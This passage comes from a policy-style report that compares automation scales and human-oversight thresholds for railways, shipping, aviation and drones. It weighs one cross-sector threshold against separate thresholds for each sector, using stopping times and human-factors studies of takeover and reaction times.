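If the overseer can no longer intervene, the flight moves to the top of the JARUS scale and becomes autonomous under European law, even though the drone is no more capable than before. Changing the cargo does not affect the flight's position on either automation scale, but it moves the flight into the category with the strictest rules.

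## The four sectors' scales side by side

The scales for trains, ships, aircraft and drones differ even in what they grade, so "level 3" can describe a train on a particular line, a whole ship or a single piece of software. These are the main ones:

| Scale | What it grades | What moves a system up a step | Where the human is at the top step | Does law use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway grades, 0 to 4 | A train on a particular line | Equipment takes over tasks from staff, or staff leave the train | In a control centre, if anywhere | In part: EU interoperability rules define automatic driving at GoA2 |
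| IMO degrees, 1 to 4 | A whole ship at one point in a voyage | Control moves ashore, the crew leaves, or software takes over decisions | Not specified, possibly on board | No: the IMO used them to review its treaties |
| Rhine levels, 0 to 5 | An inland vessel | Software takes over more of the navigation, then the handling of failures | Anywhere, with no need to be ready to act | Definitions only |
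| ABS categories | A function on a ship | Software goes from advising to deciding | Supervising | No |
| EASA AI levels, 0 to 3B | One AI system | The AI decides more, and its user loses authority | Nowhere: the system has no overseer | As guidance, which EASA applies through special conditions |
| Clough's control levels, 0 to 10 | An aircraft or a group of aircraft | The aircraft handles harder problems, then works with others | Anywhere, giving a little guidance | No |
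| JARUS levels, 0 to 5 | A function within an ODD | The machine does more of the task, then people watch it less closely | Unable to intervene in real time | No: for assessment only |

The MASS Code and the EU's drone rules are missing from the table because neither has steps of automation.

Some scales change what they measure partway up. The railway grades first measure how much of the driving is automated, then whether staff are on board. Clough's levels first measure how well a drone handles problems, then how well it works with other drones. So even within one scale, each step up does not add the same amount of automation.

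Airliners as a whole have no row in the table because EASA's levels cover only the AI systems on them. According to MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, some aircraft operators informally use three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot with flight guidance for short periods, and connecting the autopilot to the flight management computer. An ordinary airliner in cruise is at the highest of these levels, with two pilots on duty. The FAA classifies automation by type of task, and has different approval criteria for automation that controls the aircraft, such as an autothrottle, and automation that supplies information, such as a performance calculation.

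### Six questions about four operations

Actual operations are easier to compare than scales. The next table uses six questions to compare a GoA4 metro, a crewless cargo ship that an operator steers from shore, an airliner in cruise, and a delivery drone flying out of sight under EU rules. The drone follows a stored route, and its remote pilot oversees several drones at once.

| Question | GoA4 metro | Crewless ship steered from shore | Airliner in cruise | Delivery drone out of sight |
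|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The train control system | The remote operator | The autopilot, on a path the pilots chose | The drone's software |
| Who watches? | Control-centre staff, mostly on call | The remote operator, continuously | Two pilots, continuously | The remote pilot, on call |
| Where is that person? | In a control centre | In a remote operations centre | In the cockpit | In a control room |
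| How soon must they act? | Rarely within seconds, because the train can stop itself; within minutes if there is smoke on board | Within a minute or two in a harbour, half an hour in mid-ocean | Within seconds if the cabin loses pressure, but often much later | Within minutes if the battery is low; a near-collision may be too fast for anyone |
| Who brings it to a fallback state? | The train, by stopping | The operator, or the ship itself if the radio link fails | The pilots, by flying to a runway | The drone, by returning to base or landing |
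| Who is the responsible person? | Usually no individual; the operating company answers for the service | The master, who is ashore | The pilot in command | The remote pilot, alongside the company that operates the drone |

The crewless ship has more in common with the airliner than with the metro, although neither the ship nor the metro has staff on board. Someone continuously watches both the ship and the airliner, people normally have to bring the vehicle to safety, and one individual is answerable for it. The metro most resembles the drone. Software controls both, the person in charge waits elsewhere for alerts, and the vehicle can reach its fallback state unaided. Yet the metro is at the top of the railway scale, while the drone is only at about level 3 of 10 on Clough's scale.

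The MASS Code allows a flag state to designate a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. An office ashore may therefore count as an extension of the bridge for some legal purposes, which makes the distinction between onboard and remote operation less clear-cut.

The time available varies at least as much within each operation as between them, so no single figure could describe "shipping".

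Fallback states also differ in quality. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on judging them by how risky the position is, how often the vehicle has to enter it, and how long it stays there. A train halted in a tunnel is safe from most collisions, but the danger to its passengers grows as they wait. Reaching a fallback state also takes time. A metro train can stop in well under a minute, whereas an airliner in trouble over an ocean may be hours from a runway. The IMO uses the term "unsafe state" for a ship that is outside its operational envelope but not in a fallback state.

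A top-down safety system does not rule out individual responsibility. *STRIA Roadmap on Connected and Automated Transport* (Meyer, Blervaque and Haikkola, 2019), a research plan for the European Commission, describes safety as traditionally top-down in rail and aviation, and bottom-up on roads and water. The metro fits that description, since a central system permits each train to move. But aviation keeps a pilot in command, just as shipping keeps a master.

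The six questions leave out how much harm a failure could do, so a more dangerous cargo would not change any of the answers.

### Why the scales cannot be lined up in order

No conversion table can correctly match the IMO's degrees to Clough's control levels so that a higher step on one scale always corresponds to an equal or higher step on the other. The demonstration below is original to this report, but anyone can check it against the definitions.

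Suppose an operator ashore steers a ship by joystick, with nobody on board. A second ship has a full crew, but its software steers, compensates for faults and heads home if it cannot finish the trip. The officers supervise it and are ready to take over. Clough wrote his levels for aircraft, but his criteria can be applied to ships with a little judgement:

| Ship | IMO degree | Clough's level |
|---|---|---|
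| Nobody on board, operator ashore steers by joystick | 3 | 0 |
| Crew on board, software steers under supervision | 1 | About 3 |

The joystick ship is at degree 3 on the IMO scale and level 0 on Clough's, while the self-steering ship is at IMO degree 1 and about Clough's level 3. The two scales put the ships in opposite orders, so no order-preserving conversion from IMO degrees to Clough's levels can give the correct level for both.

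A crewless ship whose software steers, handles faults and works out new routes is at degree 4 and about level 4, above the joystick ship on both scales. Matching higher degrees to lower levels therefore does not fix the conversion.

Degree 1 can't be converted to a single level on Clough's scale, even if the conversion doesn't have to preserve order. Degree 1 includes both a ship whose crew steers by hand with advice from software, which is at about level 0 on Clough's scale, and the self-steering ship, which is at level 3.

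The exact levels are debatable because Clough never graded a ship. The conclusion about order holds as long as the self-steering ship ranks above the joystick ship on his scale, and it clearly does, because level 0 is for craft that a person controls remotely.

The IMO never meant its degrees as a ranking, which is a good reason not to convert them to another scale. The railway grades have the same problem, even though people generally do read them as a ranking. A GoA4 train can rank below a GoA2 train on Clough's scale. A GoA4 shuttle that repeats a fixed programme would be at about level 1. A GoA2 train, with a driver in the cab, could have software that diagnoses its own faults and works around most of them, which is closer to level 3.

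The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships avoided the problem by using a grid, which the National Academies reproduced. One axis shows whether people are on the bridge, elsewhere on the ship, or not on board. The other runs from decision support to full autonomy. The joystick ship is further along the crewing axis and the self-steering ship is further along the autonomy axis, so the grid does not rank either above the other. A British industry code takes a similar approach, advising readers to consider its six levels of control alongside the IMO's degrees because different functions on one ship may have different levels.

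### What "full automation" means

The top steps might seem the easiest to match, but the sectors use different tests for full automation:

- On railways, GoA4 means that no staff are on board.
- Under the MASS Code, an autonomous function is one in which no human determines the action, but a master must still be able to intervene.
- At EASA's level 3B, no user is involved.
- Under the EU's drone rules, a flight is autonomous if the pilot is unable to intervene.

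Imagine a passenger vehicle whose machine-learning software makes every decision. The following table applies all four tests to it, ignoring the fact that each was written for a particular kind of vehicle:

| Arrangement | GoA4? | Autonomous under the MASS Code? | EASA level 3B? | Autonomous under EU drone rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board works there; a person in an office can intervene | Yes | Yes | No | No |
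| Nobody on board works there; nobody can intervene | Yes | Yes, but it fails the Code's oversight provisions | Yes | Yes |
| A host serves the passengers; nobody can intervene | No | Yes, but it fails the Code's oversight provisions | Yes | Yes |

If someone in an office were given a button to stop the vehicle, it would no longer meet EASA's top level or the EU's definition, but it would still be GoA4. Adding an onboard host who only serves passengers would take it out of GoA4, at least on the IEC's wording, but would not change its classification under the other scales and definitions.

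Railway writers do not always follow the official definitions of the GoA levels. Pedersen (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper for the consultancy SYSTRA, recalls the Docklands Light Railway as the first "fully autonomous vehicle" he remembers, then points out that it is only GoA3. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges* describes GoA4 as having "no human intervention or supervision", which would exclude ordinary GoA4 lines with staffed control centres. Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine* includes remote staff in emergency recovery at GoA4 but lists platform doors as a requirement, while the IEC leaves that choice to a risk analysis.

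Passengers seem to care about the difference that the railway test measures. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) surveyed 519 people and found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3 but significantly lower acceptance of GoA4. Their concerns included safety, reliability, cybersecurity and the absence of staff. Equipment drives the train and watches the track at both GoA3 and GoA4, so automatic driving alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether an attendant makes a train safer.

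### Published attempts to align the scales

In 2017 Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons compared cars, trains and aircraft in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European computing research consortium. They aligned the railway grades and a set of aircraft automation levels with the SAE road scale. They described a common pattern that starts with manual driving, adds help with specific or time-limited tasks, and gradually shifts responsibility to the vehicle. They concluded that cars were only reaching partial automation, while trains and aircraft had achieved much higher levels, and gave fully autonomous metro lines as an example.

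As an account of who was driving at the time, that is fair. But it leaves out how much easier a closed track is than a public road. The scales also cannot pair off neatly, because there are five railway grades and six road levels. Going by the definitions, a rough match would be:

| Railway grade | Nearest road level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 and GoA1 | 0 | The driver does all the driving, even if signalling can stop the train |
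| GoA2 | 1 or 2 | The system controls speed; the answer depends on whether the rails count as steering |
| GoA3 and GoA4 | 4 | The train can normally stop itself, so nobody has to be ready to drive at short notice |

This match does not distinguish GoA3 from GoA4, because the road scale does not cover whether staff are on board. It also leaves road level 3 with no railway counterpart.

The gap at level 3 matters because Ponsard and colleagues were especially concerned about cars that hand control back to a driver. A driver who has been doing something else may not understand the situation, and may panic if the alarm comes late. Too many alarms can destroy the driver's trust in the system. The driver may also start monitoring the alarms instead of the road. A railway that goes from GoA2 to GoA3 skips this handover, so decades of driverless metros provide little evidence about whether it can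 be made safe.

RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, an online reference page, sets out six "unified levels" for vehicles on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space. The IMO has only four degrees, so RoboticLab adds a manual ship at the lowest level and lists a fully autonomous ship at both of the top two.

The worst mismatch is in the row for level 3, where RoboticLab puts a remotely controlled ship with no crew aboard beside a level 3 car. It describes the system as performing the task while a human intervenes when needed. This is wrong for a ship steered remotely by joystick, because the operator does all the steering. The error could have consequences because RoboticLab sees such levels as a foundation for legal responsibility and regulatory approval. A lawmaker who trusted the row might let the remote operator look away, as a level 3 driver may, leaving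 nobody steering the ship.

*Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, reviews scales from several industries to design one for construction machines. It takes a more careful approach, comparing the functions behind the scales without trying to match their levels. Clough's four columns correspond to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, while the road scale combines the first three stages into detecting and responding to objects and events.

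This comparison avoids the ordering problem but leaves out railways. TRL excluded the metro scale, along with the mining and agriculture scales, because each level in these scales mixes several stages of handling information.

TRL's separate summary of the railway grades has a more important omission, which is watching the track. It covers only starting, stopping, closing the doors and dealing with disruption. People stop watching for obstacles between GoA2 and GoA3, but the only change the summary shows in who does what is that a "train attendant" replaces a "driver" at the doors and during disruption. It also lists disruption handling at GoA4 as automatic, without mentioning the control centre.

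TRL's own framework gives observing, understanding, deciding and acting separate levels, adds a scale for responsibility and fallback, and recommends describing each machine's ODD. People from the construction industry rated it 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness. So a scheme with several scales need not be too complicated to use, although they were rating it for excavators and compactors, not ships or trains.

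TRL also reproduces a drone scale that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, adapted in 2020 from the road levels. The main addition is vertical movement, and TRL considers the two scales identical apart from necessary changes of language. However, they differ at the top, where road levels 4 and 5 make the system alone responsible for the fallback. The pilots' version lists "System / Mission Commander", so a person may still have a part in handling failures.

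Warg and colleagues tried to write a taxonomy that would work beyond roads. They separated how people and machines work together from how machines work with each other. In their example, an automated digger loads gravel into an automated truck, and neither can complete the job alone. The machines would still be collaborating whether a person supervised them closely or hardly at all. Clough's scale ranks teamwork above individual ability, so it cannot easily describe simple machines that work together. Warg and colleagues also replaced the "driving task" with a broader "operational task", which can include moving a digger's boom. This broader term would also help with trains, where a person or a system has to close the doors.

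Air traffic management has tried both a detailed scheme and a simple one. According to TRL, researchers in the European programme SESAR gave each of the four stages its own scale in 2012, with up to nine levels, and adopted the principle that a system has no single overall level. The 2020 European master plan for air traffic management nevertheless included a six-level summary that combined their work with the road scale. The summary was meant for readers who were not experts in automation, which would include most lawmakers.

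## The case for one threshold across sectors

Although the four sectors' automation scales cannot be matched step for step, a common law on human oversight would need only one threshold that applied to trains, ships, aircraft and drones.

The argument for a shared threshold starts from what people at the controls do in each sector. They notice signs of failure, such as a burning smell on a train, a frozen radar picture on a ship or an odd vibration in an aircraft. They act on these signs and may have to answer for the result. A company that removes these people needs another way to notice failures and act on them, and somebody must still be answerable, whatever kind of vehicle it runs. If the law requires all of this in one sector but not in another, people in the second have less protection for no good reason.

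The rules already differ on how many vehicles one person may oversee. In Britain, a single pilot can now control several aircraft. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found no specific law against this, according to New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones* (2026). The FAA's current rules for small commercial drones allow one drone per pilot, while the MASS Code sets no limit on ships per master.

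Vocabulary is a problem even within one sector. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (final report, May 2026) recommends harmonising the terms used across aviation legislation. Passengers can hardly be expected to learn four sets of terms. Many don't realise that a machine will largely control their flight, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020). It would be much easier to tell them whether a person is overseeing the machine.

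One threshold could also help suppliers. Vehicles in every sector need sensors, computing, a way to control movement and a link to infrastructure, according to *Advancing autonomy in transport*, a 2019 report by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body. A company that sold obstacle detection to both railways and shipowners could reuse some of its evidence about how the software behaves when nobody is supervising it. This is still mostly a prospect, since the IET found that the sectors were largely doing their research independently.

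### Orzechowski's comparison of four sectors

The most detailed comparison of the sectors' rules is in *Autonomous inland shipping* (Orzechowski, 2025). Autonomous barges on Europe's rivers and canals have no permanent rules of their own, so Orzechowski, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, looked to the rules for air, rail, road and sea transport. Her premise was that autonomous operations create "similar, if not identical, challenges" in any environment.

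Orzechowski started with the most automated operations in each sector and collected rules in English, French and German, from binding laws to industry codes. She sorted them under 16 issues that earlier research had identified for barges, such as situational awareness, operator training and accident investigation. She excluded private-law matters such as liability, as well as rules that dealt only with remote control or with crewed vehicles.

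Many of the solutions looked transferable. Regulators generally want an autonomous vehicle to be at least as safe as a conventional one, to monitor its own condition, and to reach a fallback state without human help. German law, for example, requires a self-driving car to put itself into a low-risk state if its radio link is cut. Under a guideline from the ship certification society DNV GL, a ship should do much the same when the operator ashore does not respond to an alert. Orzechowski concluded that rules for seagoing ships were the most likely to suit barges, especially where another sector had a similar rule, and that rules from the other sectors could fill gaps.

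She did not list specific rules that could not transfer but warned against blindly copying even the ship rules. Barges work in much narrower waters, with more small objects in the way, so they need more detailed technical requirements. The ship rules were also too new for regulators to have learned much from experience.

The study is good evidence that regulators in different sectors ask for similar things, but weaker evidence that the sectors face similar challenges, because Orzechowski assumed this from the start. A search based on a list of barge problems was also unlikely to find problems that barges don't have, such as being unable to stop in mid-air. The railway evidence is thin and relies heavily on German tram regulations and a policy paper from an American railway association.

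Orzechowski's material also shows disagreement about continuous monitoring, a point where a threshold might go. Some ship codes require an operator to monitor an autonomous ship at all times, while DNV GL does not expect a remote operator to monitor all the sensor information continuously. She describes her results as a "toolbox" for regulators and does not propose a common threshold.

### What the engineering bodies recommended

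The IET's first report on the subject, *Automated Vehicles* (2016), came closest to calling for common rules. Its first recommendation was that regulators develop a common approach to regulation and software standards across all transport sectors. The IET also rated how much the sectors had in common on various challenges, giving high ratings to regulation, human factors and on-board decision-making, a medium rating to handling contingencies on board, and a low one to traffic management. These ratings are expert judgements, but they suggest that sectors could share a principle of oversight more easily than a procedure for emergencies.

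For its 2019 report, the IET held a workshop with experts drawn equally from road, rail, air and sea. It then recommended a working group across government and the engineering professions, and an "Autonomy Accelerator" to help sectors share knowledge. The IET's *Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021) called for a new cross-sector standard for the safety of programmable systems.

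The National Engineering Policy Centre, which represents 43 engineering organisations, held its roundtable in January 2020 and asked whether safety expectations should be the same in every sector, but did not answer the question. It warned that existing safety cases would provide assurance only up to a point as machines made more decisions without oversight, and that fully removing the human would require new methods. Its recommendations included more collaboration between sectors and better ways to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

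Neither Orzechowski nor any of these bodies argues for a shared threshold for human oversight. She, the roundtable and the 2019 IET report argue for shared lessons. In its 2016 and 2021 reports, the IET goes further and asks for shared standards, which could include a threshold, but it does not suggest one. The case for a threshold therefore depends on whether anyone can state one that works.

### Three candidate thresholds

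There are three obvious places to put it:

- **(a) Nobody is on board.** No one on the vehicle has a job in running it. Passengers don't count, or a busy GoA4 metro would fail the test.
- **(b) Nobody has to watch continuously.** For at least part of the journey, the vehicle is designed to run safely with no one watching it, whether or not someone is on call.
- **(c) Nobody is able to intervene.** No person, on board or elsewhere, has any means of changing what the vehicle does.

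The table shows which operations would be past each threshold:

| Operation | (a) Nobody on board | (b) Nobody has to watch | (c) Nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA2 train with a driver | No | No | No |
| GoA3 train with an attendant | No | Yes | No |
| GoA4 metro with a staffed control centre | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crewless ship steered from shore | Yes | No | No |
| Ore carrier in mid-ocean, bridge empty, officer on call | No | Yes | No |
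| Airliner in cruise with two pilots | No | No | No |
| Small aircraft landing itself, pilot unconscious | No | Yes | Yes, unless a passenger can fly |
| Drone flown by joystick | Yes | No | No |
| Delivery drone with an overseer on call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone with no means of intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An inspector can check threshold (a), nobody on board, by looking. It also matters for some duties, because passengers may need help that no one is there to give. In its *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026), the Law Commission recommends safeguards for passengers on aircraft with no pilot, and potentially no cabin crew, on board. It also wants hijacking law to cover people who seize an aircraft without boarding it.

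Threshold (a) puts a drone flown by joystick on the same side of the line as a metro that drives itself, even though a person does all the drone's flying. Every ordinary drone is past this threshold, so a drone regulator could not use it to tell one operation from another. It also misses the ore carrier, where software keeps watch while the crew sleeps.

Threshold (c), that nobody is able to intervene, has the advantage that European drone law already uses it. But a company could avoid it by adding a stop button that no one could press in time. It would also cover almost nothing on the railways or at sea. A GoA4 metro carrying hundreds of passengers with no staff on board would fall on the same side of the threshold as a tram that a driver controls by hand.

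Threshold (c) is better suited to deciding when an operation needs special permission, which is roughly how the EU uses it for drones. The EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight may also make it hard for some systems to go past this threshold. The threshold comes far too late to be the point where oversight duties first change.

Threshold (b), the point at which nobody has to watch continuously, falls where the railway grades, the JARUS drone levels and EASA's AI levels already have their biggest change in oversight. Some of this agreement may come from copying the road scale, which has a similar division and has influenced other sectors. But the IEC published its standard for driverless trains in 2009, before the road scale existed, so copying can't explain all of the agreement.

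The hardest case for threshold (b) is an imagined scenario in the IET's 2019 report. A large container ship under remote pilotage is passing through the Solent, a busy strait on England's south coast, during the Cowes Week sailing regatta. The ship loses its communications, perhaps because of lightning, and stops responding to its supervisor. The weather makes it dangerous to transfer people by boat or helicopter.

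Suppose nobody on board could take over. Someone ashore was watching the ship continuously, so it had not crossed threshold (b), and a law based on that threshold would not have required it to be able to cope alone. The ship would have crossed threshold (c) only when the link failed, too late to install anything. Only threshold (a) would have imposed extra duties in advance.

### Repairing the best candidate

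Threshold (b) can cover the Solent ship if it also counts foreseeable losses of the link. A remotely piloted ship would then be past the threshold for as long as an outage might last, and its owner would have to show that the ship could operate safely on its own for that long. The IET report similarly suggests that remote pilotage may become viable only when ships can operate fully autonomously. A drone flown by joystick would also be past the threshold during an outage, but its owner might only have to show that it could land itself. The law would still treat it differently from a drone that flies a whole route unwatched.

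This change should cover only lost links. If the threshold also counted the chance that a lone driver faints, nearly every vehicle with one person at the controls would cross it.

Another weakness of threshold (b) is that a company could keep someone at a screen just to avoid crossing it. One person cannot closely watch 20 drones. In its discussion of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the IET argues that where people cannot react quickly enough, or monitor closely for long enough, to meet the safety target, the system has to meet safety-critical standards instead. A regulator could apply the same reasoning and treat a vehicle as unwatched if the person assigned to watch it could not realistically do so.

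With both changes, a vehicle would be past the threshold if it might run for a time with nobody realistically able to watch it throughout, either by design or because its link failed. This is the strongest version of the threshold because it distinguishes between operations within rail, shipping and drones, and because it addresses whether a person would notice trouble without an alert, which oversight depends on.

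### Would it change any duties?

One objection to a single threshold is that wording vague enough to fit both a metro and a delivery drone would change nobody's duties. Vague wording does cause problems. In *A Conceptual Framework for Regulating Autonomous Inland Shipping in Europe*, Orzechowski (2026) warns that companies may interpret broad goals to suit themselves, and that regulators in different places may interpret them differently. She therefore recommends clear rules for matters such as accountability and certification, and goals where technology is still developing, such as in operational performance.

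A shared threshold could combine a yes-or-no rule with a requirement for proof. The rule would depend on whether someone can realistically watch the vehicle throughout. If someone can, the law could rely on that person and focus on their training, rest and workload. If not, the company would have to prove that the vehicle can detect its own failures, alert a named person in time, and reach a fallback state unaided if nobody responds.

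On the ore carrier, the shipowner has to make sure that officers on the bridge are fit to keep a lookout. Before they could leave the bridge empty, a law common to all four sectors would require the owner to show that the ship's sensors would detect another vessel and wake an officer early enough to avoid it. The law would not need to specify how many minutes are enough.

IEC 61508 is a precedent for common rules with separate details. It is a general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, and the car and railway industries have their own versions of it. It grades how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4, but the IET notes that the definitions and values for a given grade are not consistent between applications. A shared threshold could become inconsistent in the same way if each sector decided for itself what "watching" meant, so the shared law would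 have to define that term.

Each sector would still have a lot to decide:

- how early an alert must come, since the time available to intervene varies so much
- what counts as a fallback state
- how many vehicles one person may look after
- who the responsible person is
- how safe the whole operation must be

A common threshold would need to standardise little. According to the IET, a traveller faces a one-in-a-million risk of death over about 230 miles by car, 1,000 miles by jet or 6,000 miles by train. Sectors could keep very different safety targets and still agree that nobody may remove the person watching without an adequate replacement.

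A sector's regulators could also bar its vehicles from crossing the threshold. Airliners have not crossed it today, because pilots still keep watch. The threshold would change nothing for them unless regulators allowed software to keep watch instead.

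## The case for a separate threshold in each sector

The strongest version of a shared threshold depends on whether anyone can realistically watch a vehicle throughout its journey. The case for separate thresholds also depends on whether the person watching has time to prevent an accident. The driver of a fast train may not have enough time even if they spot an obstacle at once, whereas a ship's officer in open water may have ten minutes.

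A person can prevent harm only if:

intervention time > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Intervention time runs from the alert, or from when somebody could first detect the problem if there is no alert, to the last moment at which acting still helps. If a person needs longer than that to respond, the vehicle has to reach a fallback state unaided. On this view, a legal threshold belongs at the point where people can no longer respond in time, and that point differs between trains, ships and aircraft.

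### How much time a vehicle leaves

The stopping distance of a vehicle that brakes steadily is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. A metro train at 80 km/h that brakes at 1.0 m/s² needs about 250 metres and 22 seconds to stop. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 metres and 63 seconds. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, and the gentler braking accounts for the rest of the increase.

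For ships, the IMO's manoeuvring standards set a limit of 15 ship lengths for an emergency stop from near full speed, or up to 20 for very large vessels. For a ship 300 metres long, 15 lengths is 4.5 km, which would take about 16 minutes to cover if the ship slowed evenly from 18 knots. An officer trying to avoid a collision would usually turn instead.

An airliner has to reach a runway to land, and regulators allow many twin-engine airliners to fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport. The Airbus A350 has approval for just over six hours. A small drone can often land where it is, which would take 30 seconds from the EU's usual height limit of 120 metres at an assumed descent speed of 4 metres per second.

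| Vehicle | Fallback state | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Metro train at 80 km/h | Stopped on the track | 22 seconds |
| Train at 160 km/h | Stopped on the track | 63 seconds |
| 300-metre ship at 18 knots | Stopped, if the water around it is safe | About 16 minutes |
| Twin-engine airliner on a remote route | On a runway | Up to 3 hours, or longer with special approval |
| Small drone at 120 metres | On the ground | 30 seconds |

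These times differ from the intervention time, which for a train with something on the track ahead is the sighting distance minus the braking distance, divided by the train's speed. The longer a train takes to stop, the sooner somebody has to act.

An experiment with train drivers supplies the other side of the inequality. In *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested 43 drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm high, appeared on or beside the track 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The next table compares their average reaction times with the time available to react if the train braked at 0.7 m/s². The ranges reflect differences in the cubes' size and colour and in the signalling.

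| Speed | Braking distance | Time left before braking must start | Drivers' average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 90 m | 64 seconds | 1.4 to 15.7 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 550 m | 9 seconds | 1.2 to 7.8 seconds |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | None | 1.1 to 4.8 seconds |

At 40 km/h, even the slowest average reaction time leaves plenty of time to brake. At 100 km/h, drivers took 7.8 seconds on average to react to the hardest cubes, leaving about one second to spare, so some would brake too late. At 160 km/h, a driver who braked the instant the cube appeared would still hit it at about 105 km/h.

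Real drivers would probably need longer. The participants knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view along straight track, and did not have to decide whether a cube was dangerous. As Cogan and colleagues point out, a driver on a real journey also has to choose a response.

So on a fast line, a watchful driver cannot be the main protection against obstacles at this distance. The railway has to keep the track clear or detect obstacles much earlier. A detector that raised the alarm at 2 km would give the driver of the 160 km/h train about 13 seconds to react.

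### Where a vehicle can safely stop

A stopped train stays where it is, and the signalling keeps other trains away from it. A stopped ship drifts, and its anchor is useful only in fairly shallow water, so it may hit nearby rocks within minutes. Keeping a ship still can also depend on machinery. Hoem and colleagues describe a test in Norway in which a small-scale version of a passenger ferry ran into the harbour after its positioning system failed.

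Stopping does not solve every emergency on board either. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) simulated an uncrewed river ferry on which a passenger fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers had to evacuate and the link to shore failed. Stopping might help the person in the water, but it would not put out the fire or get anyone off the ferry.

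An aeroplane cannot stop in flight because its wings need forward speed to hold it up. To reach a fallback state, it has to navigate, avoid other traffic, cope with the weather and land, which is most of what its pilots do. If a law required every vehicle to reach a fallback state unaided, a metro train could comply by braking, but an airliner would have to complete a flight. This is probably the best argument for treating aviation separately.

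Most small drones can hover until the battery runs out. They can also land quickly, though the nearest ground may be a motorway or a playground.

### Human factors research across the sectors

The time people need is harder to establish. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed research on road, air, rail and sea transport. They looked at trust in automation, takeovers from a machine, training and experience, and situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

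The main findings were similar wherever there was evidence. People who rely too heavily on automation tend to monitor it less and react more slowly, and people who have been out of the control loop are poor at taking over. Training helps, but in two aviation studies pilots responded well only to problems in the form they had practised, and badly when the problems arose in an unexpected way.

The evidence was very uneven, with 41 of the included studies on roads, 21 on aviation, nine on shipping and three on railways. One simulator study of ships' deck officers appears under all four topics. In it, five of six officers without special training missed a subtle autopilot failure, while five of six trained officers noticed it. The three railway studies were an account of a 1987 accident, a simulator study of time pressure and a case study of the Helsinki metro.

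Even the aviation figures are easy to misread. The review cites a finding that 77% of incidents in a NASA database involved overreliance on automation. It also cites a study of reports from the same database in which overreliance accounted for 2.77% of errors in situation awareness. The two figures count different things, but a regulator could draw opposite conclusions from them.

Only road research had standard measures of how quickly and how well people take over. In some of those experiments, it took four to eight seconds after a takeover before drivers looked for hidden hazards as well as they did when driving manually. In another, people who watched clips of motorway traffic kept improving at placing the other cars for up to seven seconds, and at judging distances for up to twelve.

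Papadimitriou and colleagues thought the general lessons about overreliance could transfer to every sector, but that these times would need adjusting. They noted that pilots and ships' officers usually have more time to react than drivers of trains and cars, and work in teams. People seem to fail in much the same way in every sector, which favours a common principle, but a rule for ships could not use a number of seconds taken from cars.

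### Taking over after an alert

Research since that review has begun to fill the gaps. *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 160 people, 28 of them train drivers. After each alert, participants watched a ten-second video of a remote driver's workstation and had to find the reason for the alert in the first five seconds. On average, they identified 5.3 of the eight reasons.

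Doing a demanding visual search task between alerts made people less likely to find the reason for an alert. An alert that pointed to the relevant part of the screen roughly doubled the odds of finding it compared with a simple tone. The train drivers did no better than the other participants, perhaps because the workstation was new to everybody.

Unexpectedly, participants remembered more about the scene as a whole when they had the extra task, possibly because it kept them engaged. Banning remote operators from doing anything else might therefore make them less aware of their surroundings, although it could help them in the first few seconds after an alert.

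Remote operation makes some things harder to notice. In *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations* (Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues, 2025), 24 Swiss train drivers controlled a real locomotive in a Zurich yard from an office elsewhere in the city. They managed most tasks, but could not reliably spot a brake shoe (a metal wedge that stops wagons rolling) on the track or work out exactly where the locomotive was. They also felt that the work took more time and effort than on board. Limited vision was the main reason, but they also missed feeling the locomotive move and, to some extent, hearing it.

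Ships leave more time to respond, though people also take longer. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 captains about times when a junior officer called them to the bridge. Such a call resembles an alert on a ship with an empty bridge, since the captain arrives knowing little about the problem. In the most stressful case they remembered, the captains took 3.1 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and had 8.1 minutes available.

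On average, the inequality holds by a wide margin. But some captains said they could need up to ten minutes in an emergency, and at 18 knots a ship covers three nautical miles in that time. The captains also answered from memory, and the 47 volunteers were not a representative sample.

In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the handover from the officer on watch as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective. An empty bridge would have no officer to explain what had happened, so captains might need longer to understand the situation than they do now.

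The same delay can matter a lot in one sector and very little in another. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) describes an experiment in which a reading task slowed the remote drivers of automated road vehicles by 5.3 seconds on average. That delay would take more than half of the nine seconds available on the 100 km/h train, but only about 1% of the time available on a ship with eight minutes to spare.

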